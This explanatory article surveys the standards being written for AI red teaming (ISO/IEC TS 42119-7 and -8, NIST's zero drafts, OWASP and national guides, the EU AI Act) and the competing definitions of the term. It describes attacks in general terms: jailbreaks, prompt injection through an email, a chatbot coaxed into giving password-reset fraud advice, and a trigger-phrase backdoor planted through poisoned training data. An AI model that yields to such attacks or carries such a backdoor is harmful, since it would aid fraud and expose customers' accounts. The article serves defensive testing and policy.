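# Writing formal standards for AI red teaming

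## What AI red teaming is and how a formal standard is made

AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system. People, often helped by software, look for ways to make the system fail, cause harm or help someone misuse it. The target may be a bare language model or a whole product, such as a chatbot with access to customer accounts. Model developers red-team before a release and typically mention it in the system card, the document that describes a model's tests and known risks. Government AI safety institutes also do red teaming. So far there has been little consistency in their methods. ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are now writing documents that would give them a common method.

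### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to the Prussian army of the early 19th century, which adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 2001, which US intelligence had failed to foresee, the Department of Defense set up formal red teams to guard against groupthink, and the US Army began teaching officers to challenge the assumptions behind a plan.

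Computer security adopted the practice of playing the attacker. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators do this against classified systems, and in the 1990s organizations hired "tiger teams" to do similar work. Few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term "red teaming" when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red teaming exercise up to that time.

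Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming has lost part of the military practice it came from. Military red teams questioned a plan before anyone carried it out, whereas AI companies mostly attack a model they have already built. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team ask, at the start of a project, whether the problem needs AI at all. Official definitions of red teaming still differ on how much of this wider task they include.

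### One chatbot, three kinds of test

For example, a bank might use a chatbot built on a language model to answer questions about fees and look up the logged-in customer's balance.

A penetration tester looks for a way into the software. She changes the account number in the request that the chat window sends to the bank's server, and the server returns a stranger's balance because it lacks an access check. This flaw would exist even if another program replaced the model.

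A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule. The bank asks the chatbot 500 questions about the bank's fees, checks the answers against a key and gets a score of, say, 94%, which it can compare with last month's.

A red teamer works without an answer key. For example, he poses as a fraudster and notices that a bank's chatbot gives fuller answers after a customer claims to be in distress. He builds on that over a dozen messages until the chatbot gives him detailed advice on talking the bank's staff into resetting somebody else's password. Nobody at the bank had thought to test for this, and he could not have planned the last message before he saw the reply to the first. This is exploratory testing, in which each result shapes the next test. A proposal for an ISO/IEC document on assessing text-to-text systems distinguishes red teaming from benchmarking in the same way: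 benchmarking presupposes a target or criterion for scoring, while red teaming is "adversarial and dynamic" and depends on the ingenuity of the person or model writing the prompts.

Two kinds of attack are very common in AI red teaming. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce something its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts text where the model will read it, such as in an email it has to summarize, and the model follows that text as if it were a legitimate instruction.

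Each test also needs a way to decide whether an output passes or fails, which software testers call an oracle. The penetration tester can tell by seeing a stranger's balance on the screen, and the benchmark has an answer key. The red teamer needs somebody to judge whether the advice was harmful or only repeated what the bank prints on its website, and two sensible judges may disagree.

In practice, AI red teaming overlaps with security testing more than the bank example suggests. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming, because an attacker targets the weakest part of a system, whether that is the model or the software around it. A cyber red team imitates a realistic adversary from start to finish, which involves more than looking for vulnerabilities. Drawing on an earlier literature review, the paper compares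 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers reported no preparatory stages, such as agreeing on the terms of the engagement or scanning the target. Published papers may not reflect what working teams do, but these results suggest that neither community has been testing the whole system.

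### How a document gets through ISO and IEC

A standard, in the strict sense, is a document that a recognized body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Guides from a government agency such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a security group such as the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) can be just as useful to a tester, but they are guidance and do not go through the ISO/IEC procedure.

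National standards bodies cast the votes in that procedure. A joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, handles work on AI, and the national bodies that take an active part in it are its P-members (P for participating). Companies cannot vote, but a national body can appoint their engineers to the working group that writes the text, where they act in a personal capacity and not as delegates.

A standard starts with a new work item proposal. Part 1 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026) requires the proposer to justify the project, supply a first draft or at least an outline, and nominate a project leader. The P-members then vote by correspondence. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five of them (four in a committee of 16 members or fewer) must promise to provide experts to do the work. ISO's introductory page on voting gives an outdated threshold for this step, a simple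 majority.

The committee then registers the project in its work programme. This is stage 20.00 in ISO's *Stage codes*, and the study of a working draft begins at 20.20. The planned document on red teaming, TS 42119-7, reached stage 20.00 on 15 April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Registration means that the committee has agreed to do the work, but there may be no text yet beyond an outline.

| Stage | Document | Who decides, and in what time | For a technical specification |
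|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | P-members vote, normally 12 weeks | Same |
| Preparatory | Working draft | Working group reaches consensus | Same |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment, 8 to 16 weeks; the chair judges consensus | Optional |
| Enquiry | Enquiry draft | All national bodies vote, 12 weeks | No such stage |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote, 6 weeks | 8-week ballot |
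| Publication | International Standard | ISO and IEC publish | ISO and IEC publish |

Most of the argument over content happens at the committee stage, where the committee has to respond to every comment. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto, and the committee's leadership alone decides whether consensus exists.

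If a project goes through every stage at the default periods, votes and consultations take 38 weeks, not counting drafting. ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has spent more than 36 months in the work programme without reaching the approval stage, though an International Standard can get one extension of up to a year.

### Technical specifications, "shall" and "should"

The "TS" in TS 42119-7 stands for technical specification. ISO publishes a technical specification when the work is still under technical development, or when agreement on an International Standard is not yet possible. The document is meant for immediate use and for collecting feedback, and it may later become a full standard.

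An International Standard requires more agreement than a technical specification. A technical specification needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting. An International Standard needs the same two-thirds, and no more than a quarter of all votes can be against it. Suppose that 30 national bodies vote, all of them P-members, with 21 in favour and nine against for stated technical reasons. The 70% in favour is enough to approve a technical specification, but the 30% against is too many for an International Standard. ISO and IEC also permit competing technical specifications on one subject, provided that none conflicts with an existing International Standard.

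A technical specification can nonetheless contain strict provisions. TS 42119-2, the overview of AI testing published in November 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025), contains both requirements and guidance. How strict a provision is depends on its verb. Part 2 of the ISO/IEC directives (2021) defines a requirement, written with "shall", as an objectively verifiable criterion from which a user may not deviate while claiming conformity. A recommendation, written with "should", marks a course of action as particularly suitable without ruling out others.

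For example, a red teaming standard might state that the team *shall* keep a log of every prompt and response, which an assessor could check. It might also state that the team *should* include a native speaker of each language the product supports. A testing firm that didn't follow this recommendation could still claim conformity, though its client might ask for an explanation.

The word "shall" does not by itself make a standard binding. According to ISO/IEC, a document does not oblige anyone to follow it, but legislation or a contract that refers to it can.

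### Why standardize, and the worry about it

One reason to write a standard is to agree on what terms mean. Majumdar and colleagues report that the field lacks consensus on the scope and structure of AI red teaming and on how to assess it. A developer that announces it has red-teamed a model may have paid outside experts to attack it for a month or run a script of stock prompts overnight, and readers cannot tell which. The official scope of TS 42119-7 accordingly puts definitions and terminology first.

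Another aim of a standard is to give different teams a procedure they can repeat. The proposal for the ISO/IEC document on text-to-text systems describes present methods as fragmented and says that model developers are asking for standardization. According to the proposal, a standard would make assessments consistent and reproducible, and results easier to compare and trust. Reproducibility has limits, though, because two teams can follow the same steps for planning, recording and reporting and still find different flaws if their testers think of different things to try.

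The remaining reason is regulation and assurance. A legislator who wants developers to red-team their systems, or a hospital that wants a supplier to do so, needs something definite to cite, such as a numbered document with "shall" provisions. An auditor can only give an opinion unless there are stated requirements, so the document also makes possible conformity assessment, in which a tester, auditor or certifier checks whether a product or service meets those requirements.

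A standard is largely a list, so it may work against red teaming, which is valuable because it finds problems nobody had listed. Sinha and colleagues note that AI models routinely succeed and fail in ways people do not predict, and that it is often unclear how to begin looking for failures that appear only in rare situations. A team that works down a list of provisions will tend to look where the committee looked, possibly several years earlier.

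The ISO/IEC drafting rules make it harder to write a standard for red teaming. They allow only requirements that someone can verify, and they forbid subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong", which presumably rules out "sufficiently creative" too. Requirements should also specify performance wherever possible. For example, a standard for tables should state what load and tilt a table must withstand, rather than prescribe four wooden legs. For a red team, performance would mean something like finding the serious flaws, but nobody knows how many serious flaws a system has, so no assessor could confirm that a team had found them. An assessor can confirm the hours worked, the roles filled, the risk categories covered and the logs kept, but a team could meet requirements on all of these and still find nothing important. However, the rules do allow requirements on a process where testing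 the end product is not enough, as with pressure vessels, and a document need not standardize every aspect of its subject.

People in the field disagree about how much harm structure would do. Sinha and colleagues reject the view that modelling AI red teaming on cybersecurity would stifle it by imposing the wrong structure at a time of rapid change. They reply that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and networked devices, and brought structure to each without stalling. This precedent is encouraging but not decisive because, by their own account, common flaws in ordinary software tend to come from specific, isolated mistakes, which are much easier to write down in advance than the failures of a language model. Majumdar and colleagues take a position somewhere in between, arguing that much of what is now called AI red teaming could be structured and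 automated, while the rest requires a different way of thinking.

The text-to-text document is meant to avoid the crudest kind of checklist by setting out objectives and the concerns an assessment must cover, without figures such as a minimum number of prompts. This protects the tester's freedom, but with fewer fixed quantities, each assessor has to rely more on personal judgment to decide whether a team did enough. That makes it harder to produce comparable results, which were a main reason for writing the document.

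## The documents now being written and what force each has

ISO and IEC have not yet published a standard for AI red teaming, so nobody can claim conformity with one. Their project to write one, TS 42119-7, had not visibly moved past registration by late August 2026. A team running an exercise now should take its procedure from guidance, such as the red teaming guides from OWASP and Japan's AI Safety Institute. If its client also wants a conformity claim, the team can apply TS 42119-2, the general specification for testing AI. Such a claim would cover how the team chose and documented its tests, but would be little evidence of the quality of the red teaming.

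### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, a set of software testing standards, to AI systems. The tester chooses tests based on the risks of the system and of how its developers build and maintain it. Where the 29119 series already specifies a technique, Part 2 adds detail on using it for AI, so a user will probably need both. A catalogue entry lists auditors and regulators among Part 2's intended users.

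If the bank with the chatbot wanted to claim conformity with Part 2, it would identify risks, such as the chatbot disclosing a stranger's balance, select tests to match and keep records that an assessor can inspect. The scope of Part 2 does not mention red teaming, and the proposal for Part 8 describes that document as high-level guidance for every type of AI, so the bank could probably satisfy the assessor without asking a tester to improvise.

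The German standards institute DIN classes the ISO/IEC document as a "pre-standard", which reflects the lower rank of a technical specification. The ISO/IEC listing showed Part 3, on verification and validation analysis, as a draft technical specification in 2026. Older documents cite ISO/IEC 17847, which appears to be the same project.

Part 7 will cover red teaming. South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) proposed it and supplies the editor, according to Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*. A joint working group with members from SC 42 and SC 7, the subcommittee for software and systems engineering, drafts the text. This joint membership probably explains the plan to align the procedure with the 29119 series.

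In late August 2026, DIN still listed the ISO/IEC project as an approved work item (AWI). Despite that listing, the working group may already have a complete draft, because the committee stage is optional for a technical specification. Under the 36-month rule, ISO and IEC would cancel the project if it had not reached the approval stage by mid-April 2028. Anyone who wants to influence the text before then has to go through a national body. In Germany that means DIN's working committee on trustworthiness.

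Part 7 may not support a conformity claim even after publication. According to its ISO/IEC scope, it will provide "guidance" for conducting red teaming and "recommendations" for making it part of an AI system's life cycle. Unlike the scope of Part 2, this scope doesn't mention requirements. If the drafters keep to that wording, most provisions will use "should". A hospital that wants its supplier to prove it red-teamed a product properly would have to turn the recommendations into contract terms itself. The drafters might still include some requirements, though, since the wording of a scope isn't conclusive.

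Part 8, the document on text-to-text systems, looks more useful for conformity claims, because its scope promises "requirements and guidance".

Part 8 is a technical specification, according to its official project page, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, so it will need less agreement to pass than an international standard would. In IMDA and EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the two Singaporean government agencies announced on 20 April 2026 that their country had put forward "a new international standard", the first of its kind for testing generative AI. The agencies may have meant only that an international body was writing it.

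The project began before April 2026. Voting on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the ISO/IEC project record. The April event was a discussion at the 17th plenary meeting of SC 42 in Singapore, which the agencies expected more than 250 experts to attend. By June 2026 the working group had prepared a draft, but the project was still at stage 20.00.

Part 8 also depends on unfinished work. Its scope refers to "existing standards" such as Part 7 and ISO/IEC 23282, which covers evaluating language-processing systems. Both were still in development when Singapore made the proposal. If Part 8 is published before Part 7, assessors could face a requirement that relies on a procedure Part 7 does not yet provide.

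### NIST's zero drafts

NIST is trying to speed up this process from outside the committees. In March 2025 it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are preliminary texts of standards that are as thorough as possible. NIST prepares them with public comment and then hands them to a standards body. According to NIST, people had repeatedly raised two needs that are hard to meet together, which are to produce AI standards quickly and to get contributions from many people who do not normally take part in standardization.

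NIST first proposes topics and asks the public which to take up. For each topic it selects, it releases a concept paper or outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it after further comments. The draft on testing goes next to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would have to propose the draft as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it.

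From that point, NIST expects to have no more influence over the resulting standard than a typical contributor to a national body (*Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing*, 2025). SC 42 could rewrite the draft or decline to take it up. Any time saved would come mainly from drafting, since an ordinary proposer can arrive with just an outline. The committee's ballots would take as long as they do for any other project.

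The pilot covers two of the four topics NIST first offered. One is public documentation of AI models and datasets. The other is testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the one that bears on red teaming.

The July 2025 TEVV outline offers red teamers very little. NIST notes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with other uses in AI and in other fields, and it intends to avoid such inconsistencies. Red teaming is not among the terms NIST commits to defining in the outline, though it may add terms for specific methods later. NIST would describe most methods in detail only in an appendix, "if at all", because they are so diverse and some are immature. An entry would cover a method's inputs, outputs, strengths and limitations and the situations it suits. A team could use it to decide whether to red-team, but would need another document to run the exercise.

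The main text would cover decisions made before testing. An organization would work out what it needs to know about a system and whether an evaluation can answer that. It would then settle the budget, the independence of the assessors and how to respond to their findings. NIST gives the example of an organization that sets out to assess a system's security but examines only the model, so its findings leave out the infrastructure and don't reflect the security of the whole system. Sinha and colleagues found much the same gap in published research on AI red teaming.

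NIST and SC 42 seem to disagree about timing. In July 2025 NIST thought the field was developing too quickly for a specific or technical standard, but three months earlier SC 42 had registered Part 7, a project on red teaming methods. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Part 7 is a technical specification, which ISO and IEC reserve for subjects that are still developing. Still, NIST's caution is a good reason to treat the first edition as provisional.

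A year after publishing the TEVV outline, NIST had not released a full draft. It took comments on the outline until 12 September 2025, and on 30 July 2026 its project page still offered only the outline. The draft on documentation came out in July 2026, and the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) described it as the first document from the pilot.

The work now has an assigned group, the AI TEVV Zero Draft group, which is one of six task groups in the NIST AI Consortium. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) reported on 29 May that NIST had given this name to its AI Safety Institute Consortium, a body of outside organizations that work with the agency. According to ExecutiveGov, the group will provide tools for judging whether AI systems meet their design requirements and suit their intended uses. NIST (2026) expected the consortium's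 activities to resume in earnest in August.

Even if a full draft appears late in 2026, it must go through public comment, a revision, a decision by INCITS/AI and a 12-week vote in SC 42 before the committee begins its own drafting. Publication before 2028 looks unlikely. This draft is separate from NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), also called NIST AI 200-2, on which the agency took comments until 6 October 2026.

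### Guidance for use now, and one European Standard

Publishers of guidance can react faster than the ISO/IEC committees. Japan's AI Safety Institute released its red teaming guide in October 2024, according to the ISO/IEC proposal for Part 8, which cites the guide as an example of what government institutes do. Japan also has a separate guide on which aspects of AI safety to evaluate, and it is easy to confuse with the red teaming guide. *AI セキュリティ短信 2026 年 8 月号* (2026), an AI security bulletin from Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), dates version 1.20 of the evaluation guide to 7 July 2026.

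South Korea has the newest national text. The Ministry of Science and ICT and the Korea Internet and Security Agency published a guide to AI security red teaming on 7 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026) dates the release to 8 July, alongside a companion document on major security threats. The ministry issued them because it considered conventional security frameworks increasingly inadequate for assessing threats to AI. The guide sorts red-teaming targets into four layers. Although ETRI leads the work on Part 7, different institutions issued this guide, so it is not a reliable preview of the ISO/IEC text.

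OWASP published its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* in January 2025 and added a manual in 2026. It also has a guide for buyers, the *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, which Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026) covered in February. The criteria treat simple chatbots and search assistants separately from agents, which are AI systems that take actions through software tools. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published its *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in May 2025. A team can reasonably start with OWASP's red teaming guide and add the Cloud Security Alliance's if it is testing an agent.

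A testing firm can say it followed any of these guides, but this is weaker than a conformity claim because two firms could both say it after carrying out quite different parts of the same guide. A buyer can fix this by listing in the contract the steps the firm must carry out and the evidence it must hand over.

Unlike these guides, ETSI EN 304 223 is a full standard. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) published it on 15 January 2026 after national standards organizations voted to approve it, according to IDM's *Global Framework to Secure AI Systems* (2026). It sets baseline cybersecurity requirements for AI models and systems under 13 principles, from secure design to secure end of life, according to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* (2026). A company can claim conformity with it, but the claim would concern the security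 of an AI system over its whole life, of which red teaming would be at most a small part.

The standard developed from a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. Under the code, developers "shall" test models and systems before releasing them and "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills. The code does not set out how those testers should attack the system, so a company following it still needs one of the red teaming guides.

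EN 304 223 builds on an ETSI technical specification, TS 104 223, so turning a specification on AI security into a full standard has a recent precedent. TS 42119-7 could take a similar path, though probably more slowly, because a committee can agree on baseline security measures more easily than on how to look for unknown failures.

| Body | Document | Latest confirmed status | Type | Can anyone claim conformity? |
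|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | TS 42119-2, overview of testing AI | Published November 2025 | Technical specification | Yes, for the general testing process |
| ISO/IEC | TS 42119-7, red teaming | Registered 15 April 2025; same status late August 2026 | Technical specification in development | No, and the scope promises only guidance |
| ISO/IEC | TS 42119-8, text-to-text systems | Working group draft, June 2026 | Technical specification in development | Not yet; the scope includes requirements |
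| NIST | TEVV zero draft | Outline July 2025; no full draft by 30 July 2026 | Preliminary draft for a standards body | No |
| ETSI | EN 304 223, AI cybersecurity | Published 15 January 2026 | European Standard | Yes, for baseline security |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Red teaming guide | Released October 2024 | Guidance | No |
| Korean ministry and security agency | AI security red teaming guide | Published July 2026 | Guidance | No |
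| OWASP | *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* | Published January 2025 | Guidance | No |
| OWASP | Red teaming manual | Published 2026 | Guidance | No |
| OWASP | *Vendor Evaluation Criteria* | In circulation by February 2026 | Guidance for buyers | No |
| Cloud Security Alliance | *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* | Published May 2025 | Guidance | No |

### Laws that call for adversarial testing

Since 4 March 2026, Australian law has required manufacturers of internet-connected consumer devices to meet security standards based on another ETSI document, the voluntary standard EN 303 645, as IDM notes. Laws that mention red teaming have so far tended not to specify how to do it.

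Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing aimed at finding and reducing systemic risks. An annex on technical documentation calls for a detailed description of adversarial testing where applicable, and gives red teaming as an example. The Act does not specify how long the testing should last or what counts as a failure.

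The EU AI Act calls for standardized protocols, but the standards bodies have not yet finished those for red teaming. Until they do, Article 55 lets companies rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 lists red teaming as one of several acceptable evaluation methods, along with benchmarks, simulations and studies of how much a model helps a human user. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

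In its present form, TS 42119-7 will not replace the code. Only a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity with the Act. A harmonised standard is a European Standard that one of the three European standards organizations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) adopts at the Commission's request, and it gives the presumption only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A technical specification does not qualify, even if a European organization adopts it. EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that alone does not create the presumption. A company could still cite TS 42119-7 as evidence that its testing reflected the state of the art, and the Commission would decide how much weight to give it.

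For high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, Article 9 of the Act instead requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which is close to the definition of a benchmark. A provider that red-teamed such a system would still have to run tests with measures and pass marks fixed in advance.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests and directed NIST to write guidelines for such testing. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

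Some state laws offer a defence to companies that test. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, a company can use the defence if it discovers its own violation through adversarial or red-team testing, but the Act prescribes no method. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, had a similar defence and relied on NIST for the meaning of "red teaming". A year later NIST acknowledged in its outline that people in AI use the term inconsistently, so a company relying on Colorado's defence might have struggled to tell whether its tests counted.

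## Defining the term and setting the scope

Government agencies and standards bodies define AI red teaming differently, so a company may have red-teamed its product under one definition and not under another. The definitions differ on what the team tests, whose behaviour it imitates and whether it may work for the developer. Anyone writing a standard or a contract has to settle these points first, because they determine what the testers do.

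### The published definitions

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the order's definition, this testing often takes place in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developers. Dedicated teams most often do it, using adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour, limitations and risks of misuse.

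Readers differed on whether this testing had to be adversarial. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, in *AI hacking in the White House's executive order*, noted that the definition went beyond security and did not necessarily require adversarial attacks. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) paraphrased the definition as testing "using adversarial methods", without saying they were optional. The center's reading better fits the definition's phrase "most often". The Carnegie Mellon document also records Professor Heidari's argument that the order left open what an exercise involves and how to conduct one effectively.

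NIST's glossary entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* contains the first sentence of the revoked order's definition but not the sentence about adversarial methods. Read literally, the entry covers almost any organized search for flaws in an AI system.

NIST also helps red teams decide what to look for. In *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1), Autio, Schwartz and colleagues (2024) adapted the agency's voluntary risk framework to generative AI. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account of a red teaming exercise, lists AI 600-1 among the best-known typologies of risk, but repeats the common criticism that such typologies are too general to apply directly in most exercises.

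The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a stricter definition. *AI Red Teaming*, by CISA officials Spring and Bawa, defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". It treats red teaming as a subset of testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) for AI, which is itself a subset of TEVV for software. Spring and Bawa argue that ordinary software already has the problems people think are special to AI. In 1986, for example, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations run in the wrong order. Such errors are often unpredictable and hard to reproduce. This is a good argument for reusing software testing methods, but it doesn't explain how red teaming differs from other kinds of TEVV.

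The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) defines red teaming as checking whether an organization's countermeasures and response arrangements work, given how attackers target AI systems. Attackers are people who intend to abuse or destroy those systems. The institute uses "AI Safety" broadly, to include fairness, privacy, security and transparency. Its guide covers systems that include a large language model.

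OWASP uses the term "AI red teaming" in more than one way. Its *AI security testing* page describes AI red teaming as the wider activity and AI security testing as the part in which testers simulate attacks to see whether the model withstands them. OWASP leaves conventional penetration testing to other guides. Its red teaming guide has a wider scope, from flaws in the model to problems in connecting it to other systems (OWASP, 2025). OWASP's newer manual covers security, safety and robustness.

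### The scopes of Parts 7 and 8

The working draft of TS 42119-7 is not public, so any description of it is secondhand. Asia Business Daily reports that the method ETRI proposed "aggressively explores and tests" the safety of AI systems. According to the newspaper, the method can identify problems in advance, such as generative AI providing incorrect information or somebody bypassing its user protections to exploit it. This is not a formal definition, but the examples suggest that ETRI has ordinary errors in mind as well as attacks.

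ISO/IEC's published scope describes Part 7 as "technology-agnostic" guidance that applies to all types of AI systems. That would include a bank's fraud detector, which scores transactions for risk and takes no prompts. An attacker might try to get past it by splitting a large transfer into amounts that look normal. OWASP calls this kind of attack evasion and lists it among the main threats to AI that makes predictions.

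The scope of Part 8 is much narrower. It covers systems that take text and return text, and red teaming is only one of the methods it would include for assessing their quality. The proposal limits red teaming to safety testing with prompts. According to ISO/IEC, this excludes wider penetration testing and techniques such as model inversion and data poisoning. Model inversion means reconstructing training data from a model's outputs, and data poisoning means tampering with the training data.

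The proposers' reason is that governments and industry currently do most of their red teaming with prompts. The committee can draw on that experience, which makes the document easier to write, but a buyer can learn little from testers' habits about where the danger lies. Suppose an attacker slips examples into the bank's training data that teach the chatbot to reveal account details whenever a message contains a certain odd phrase. Testers who only send prompts would find the flaw if one of them happened to type that phrase.

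The boundary is also unclear. Many chatbots search a collection of documents before they answer, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). OWASP recommends testing these chatbots by changing the documents in ways a real attacker could, such as editing a wiki page, and checking whether the answers change. The tester has tampered with data, but the altered text reaches the model as part of its prompt. Part 8 needs to specify whether this counts as data poisoning. If it does, an assessor following Part 8 could skip one of the more realistic attacks on a bank's chatbot.

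Part 7 has to apply equally to a fraud detector and a chatbot, so a team that turns to it for whatever Part 8 leaves out will probably find little detail on how to attack either.

### Three tests of one chatbot

Suppose three of the bank's employees test its chatbot. The first spends a day talking to it, trying to get advice that would help a fraudster and changing her approach after each reply. The second runs a script overnight that sends 500 fixed prompts that imitate attacks and scores the answers against a list of forbidden content. The third has found a colleague's leaked password and uses it, with permission, to try to log in to the cloud account where the bank runs the chatbot. If he gets in, he can rewrite the chatbot's instructions.

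Some of the answers below are matters of interpretation, because nobody wrote these definitions with such cases in mind.

| Definition | Conversation | 500 fixed prompts | Cloud account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the account is part of the AI system |
| NIST glossary | Yes, if she works to some structure | Yes | Yes, on the same condition as the order |
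| CISA, per Spring and Bawa | No, because the tester is an employee | No, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Yes | Yes, though not enough alone | Probably |
| OWASP, security testing page | Yes | Yes | No, this is conventional security testing |
| TS 42119-7, per Asia Business Daily and the official scope | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| TS 42119-8 proposal, per ISO/IEC | Yes | No, this is benchmarking | No, this is penetration testing |

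If the bank hired an outside firm to do the same work, all three answers in the CISA row would probably change to yes.

The overnight script is the most awkward case. Under the executive order or the NIST glossary, the bank could run only this script and truthfully say it had red-teamed the chatbot. Under the Part 8 proposal, it would have run a benchmark, because it fixed the scoring criteria in advance. Under that proposal, the ingenuity can come from a model or a human, so a program that read each reply and wrote a new attack in response would count as red teaming.

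### Finding flaws or measuring them

A tester who only has to find flaws can abandon an approach that isn't working and follow up an odd reply. One transcript is enough to prove that a chatbot can give a fraudster useful advice. If she also has to report how often it does so, she must stop exploring and send the same messages repeatedly.

The argument for measuring is that a language model may respond differently each time. The bank would want to fix a flaw that appears once in 200 attempts, but probably less urgently than one that appears in every second attempt. OWASP therefore asks teams testing agents to report how often they could reproduce a finding, rather than a single pass or fail. The Japanese definition also leans towards measurement, because checking whether a countermeasure works usually means asking how well it works.

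A team can both find flaws and measure how often the prompts that expose them work, if the scope allows time for it. The testers explore first, then repeat the prompts that worked, unchanged, on the same version of the product. Whether the resulting rate can be compared with another team's is a separate problem. If the scope covers only finding flaws, the client shouldn't treat a short list of findings as evidence that the product is safe.

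### The model or the whole system

A company that develops a model and sells it to thousands of businesses can't test every product they build with it. It can test the model, and repairing a flaw in the model helps all of those products. Testing the model alone also makes failures easier to explain. When a product refuses a request, the tester may not know whether the model refused or a filter blocked the message.

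Attackers, however, usually face the whole product. OWASP recommends sending attacks through the system's own interface so that the test includes the filters real users encounter. It also describes a failure that a test of the model alone would miss. A chatbot with document search may fetch a file the user has no right to see, and the model may then decline to use it. A tester reading the conversation would see a correct refusal, but OWASP counts the test as failed because the file has already left the area where it was supposed to stay.

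In practice, access often determines the scope. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that organizations commonly use models developed elsewhere, sometimes over an internet connection to another company's service. In that position, the bank could test its filters, its document search and the chatbot's access to accounts, but it could only examine the model from outside. A scope should therefore name the parts the team can reach and the parts it can't, since "the AI system" could mean either the product or everything behind it.

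### Security, safety and what falls between them

Spring and Bawa take their definitions of safety and security from NIST. Security is resistance to intentional, unauthorized acts meant to harm or damage a system. Safety means that, under defined conditions, the system does not lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment.

The employee who tries to enter the cloud account is testing security. The fraudster who gets advice from the chatbot endangers somebody's property but leaves the system undamaged, so this is mainly a safety case. If the chatbot gives vaguer answers about loans to customers with foreign names, the problem fits neither definition well, because nobody has attacked the chatbot and the customers' life, health and property are not in any obvious danger. A team with the scope "safety and security" could reasonably leave this problem out, although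 the executive order listed discriminatory outputs and the Japanese institute includes fairness.

Separate scopes for security and safety make sense where the skills differ. Someone who is good at breaking into cloud accounts may be a poor judge of loan advice. A small team will also do better work on a short list of harms. The argument for combining the scopes is that one kind of problem can lead to the other. Spring and Bawa want evaluators to pay particular attention to security flaws that an attacker could exploit to cause a safety problem. For example, if someone rewrites a hospital chatbot's instructions so that it recommends the wrong dose, a security team might record the break-in without asking what happens to the patient.

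Either way, a list of specific harms is more useful to the testers than the labels, because they can work out what to try from an entry like "unequal answers about loans."

### Attackers and ordinary users

Under the Japanese definition, the team considers how attackers would approach the system. This gives testers a clear question to answer about what an attacker with a given level of access could achieve. It also distinguishes red teaming from ordinary quality testing, which already checks whether a product answers correctly.

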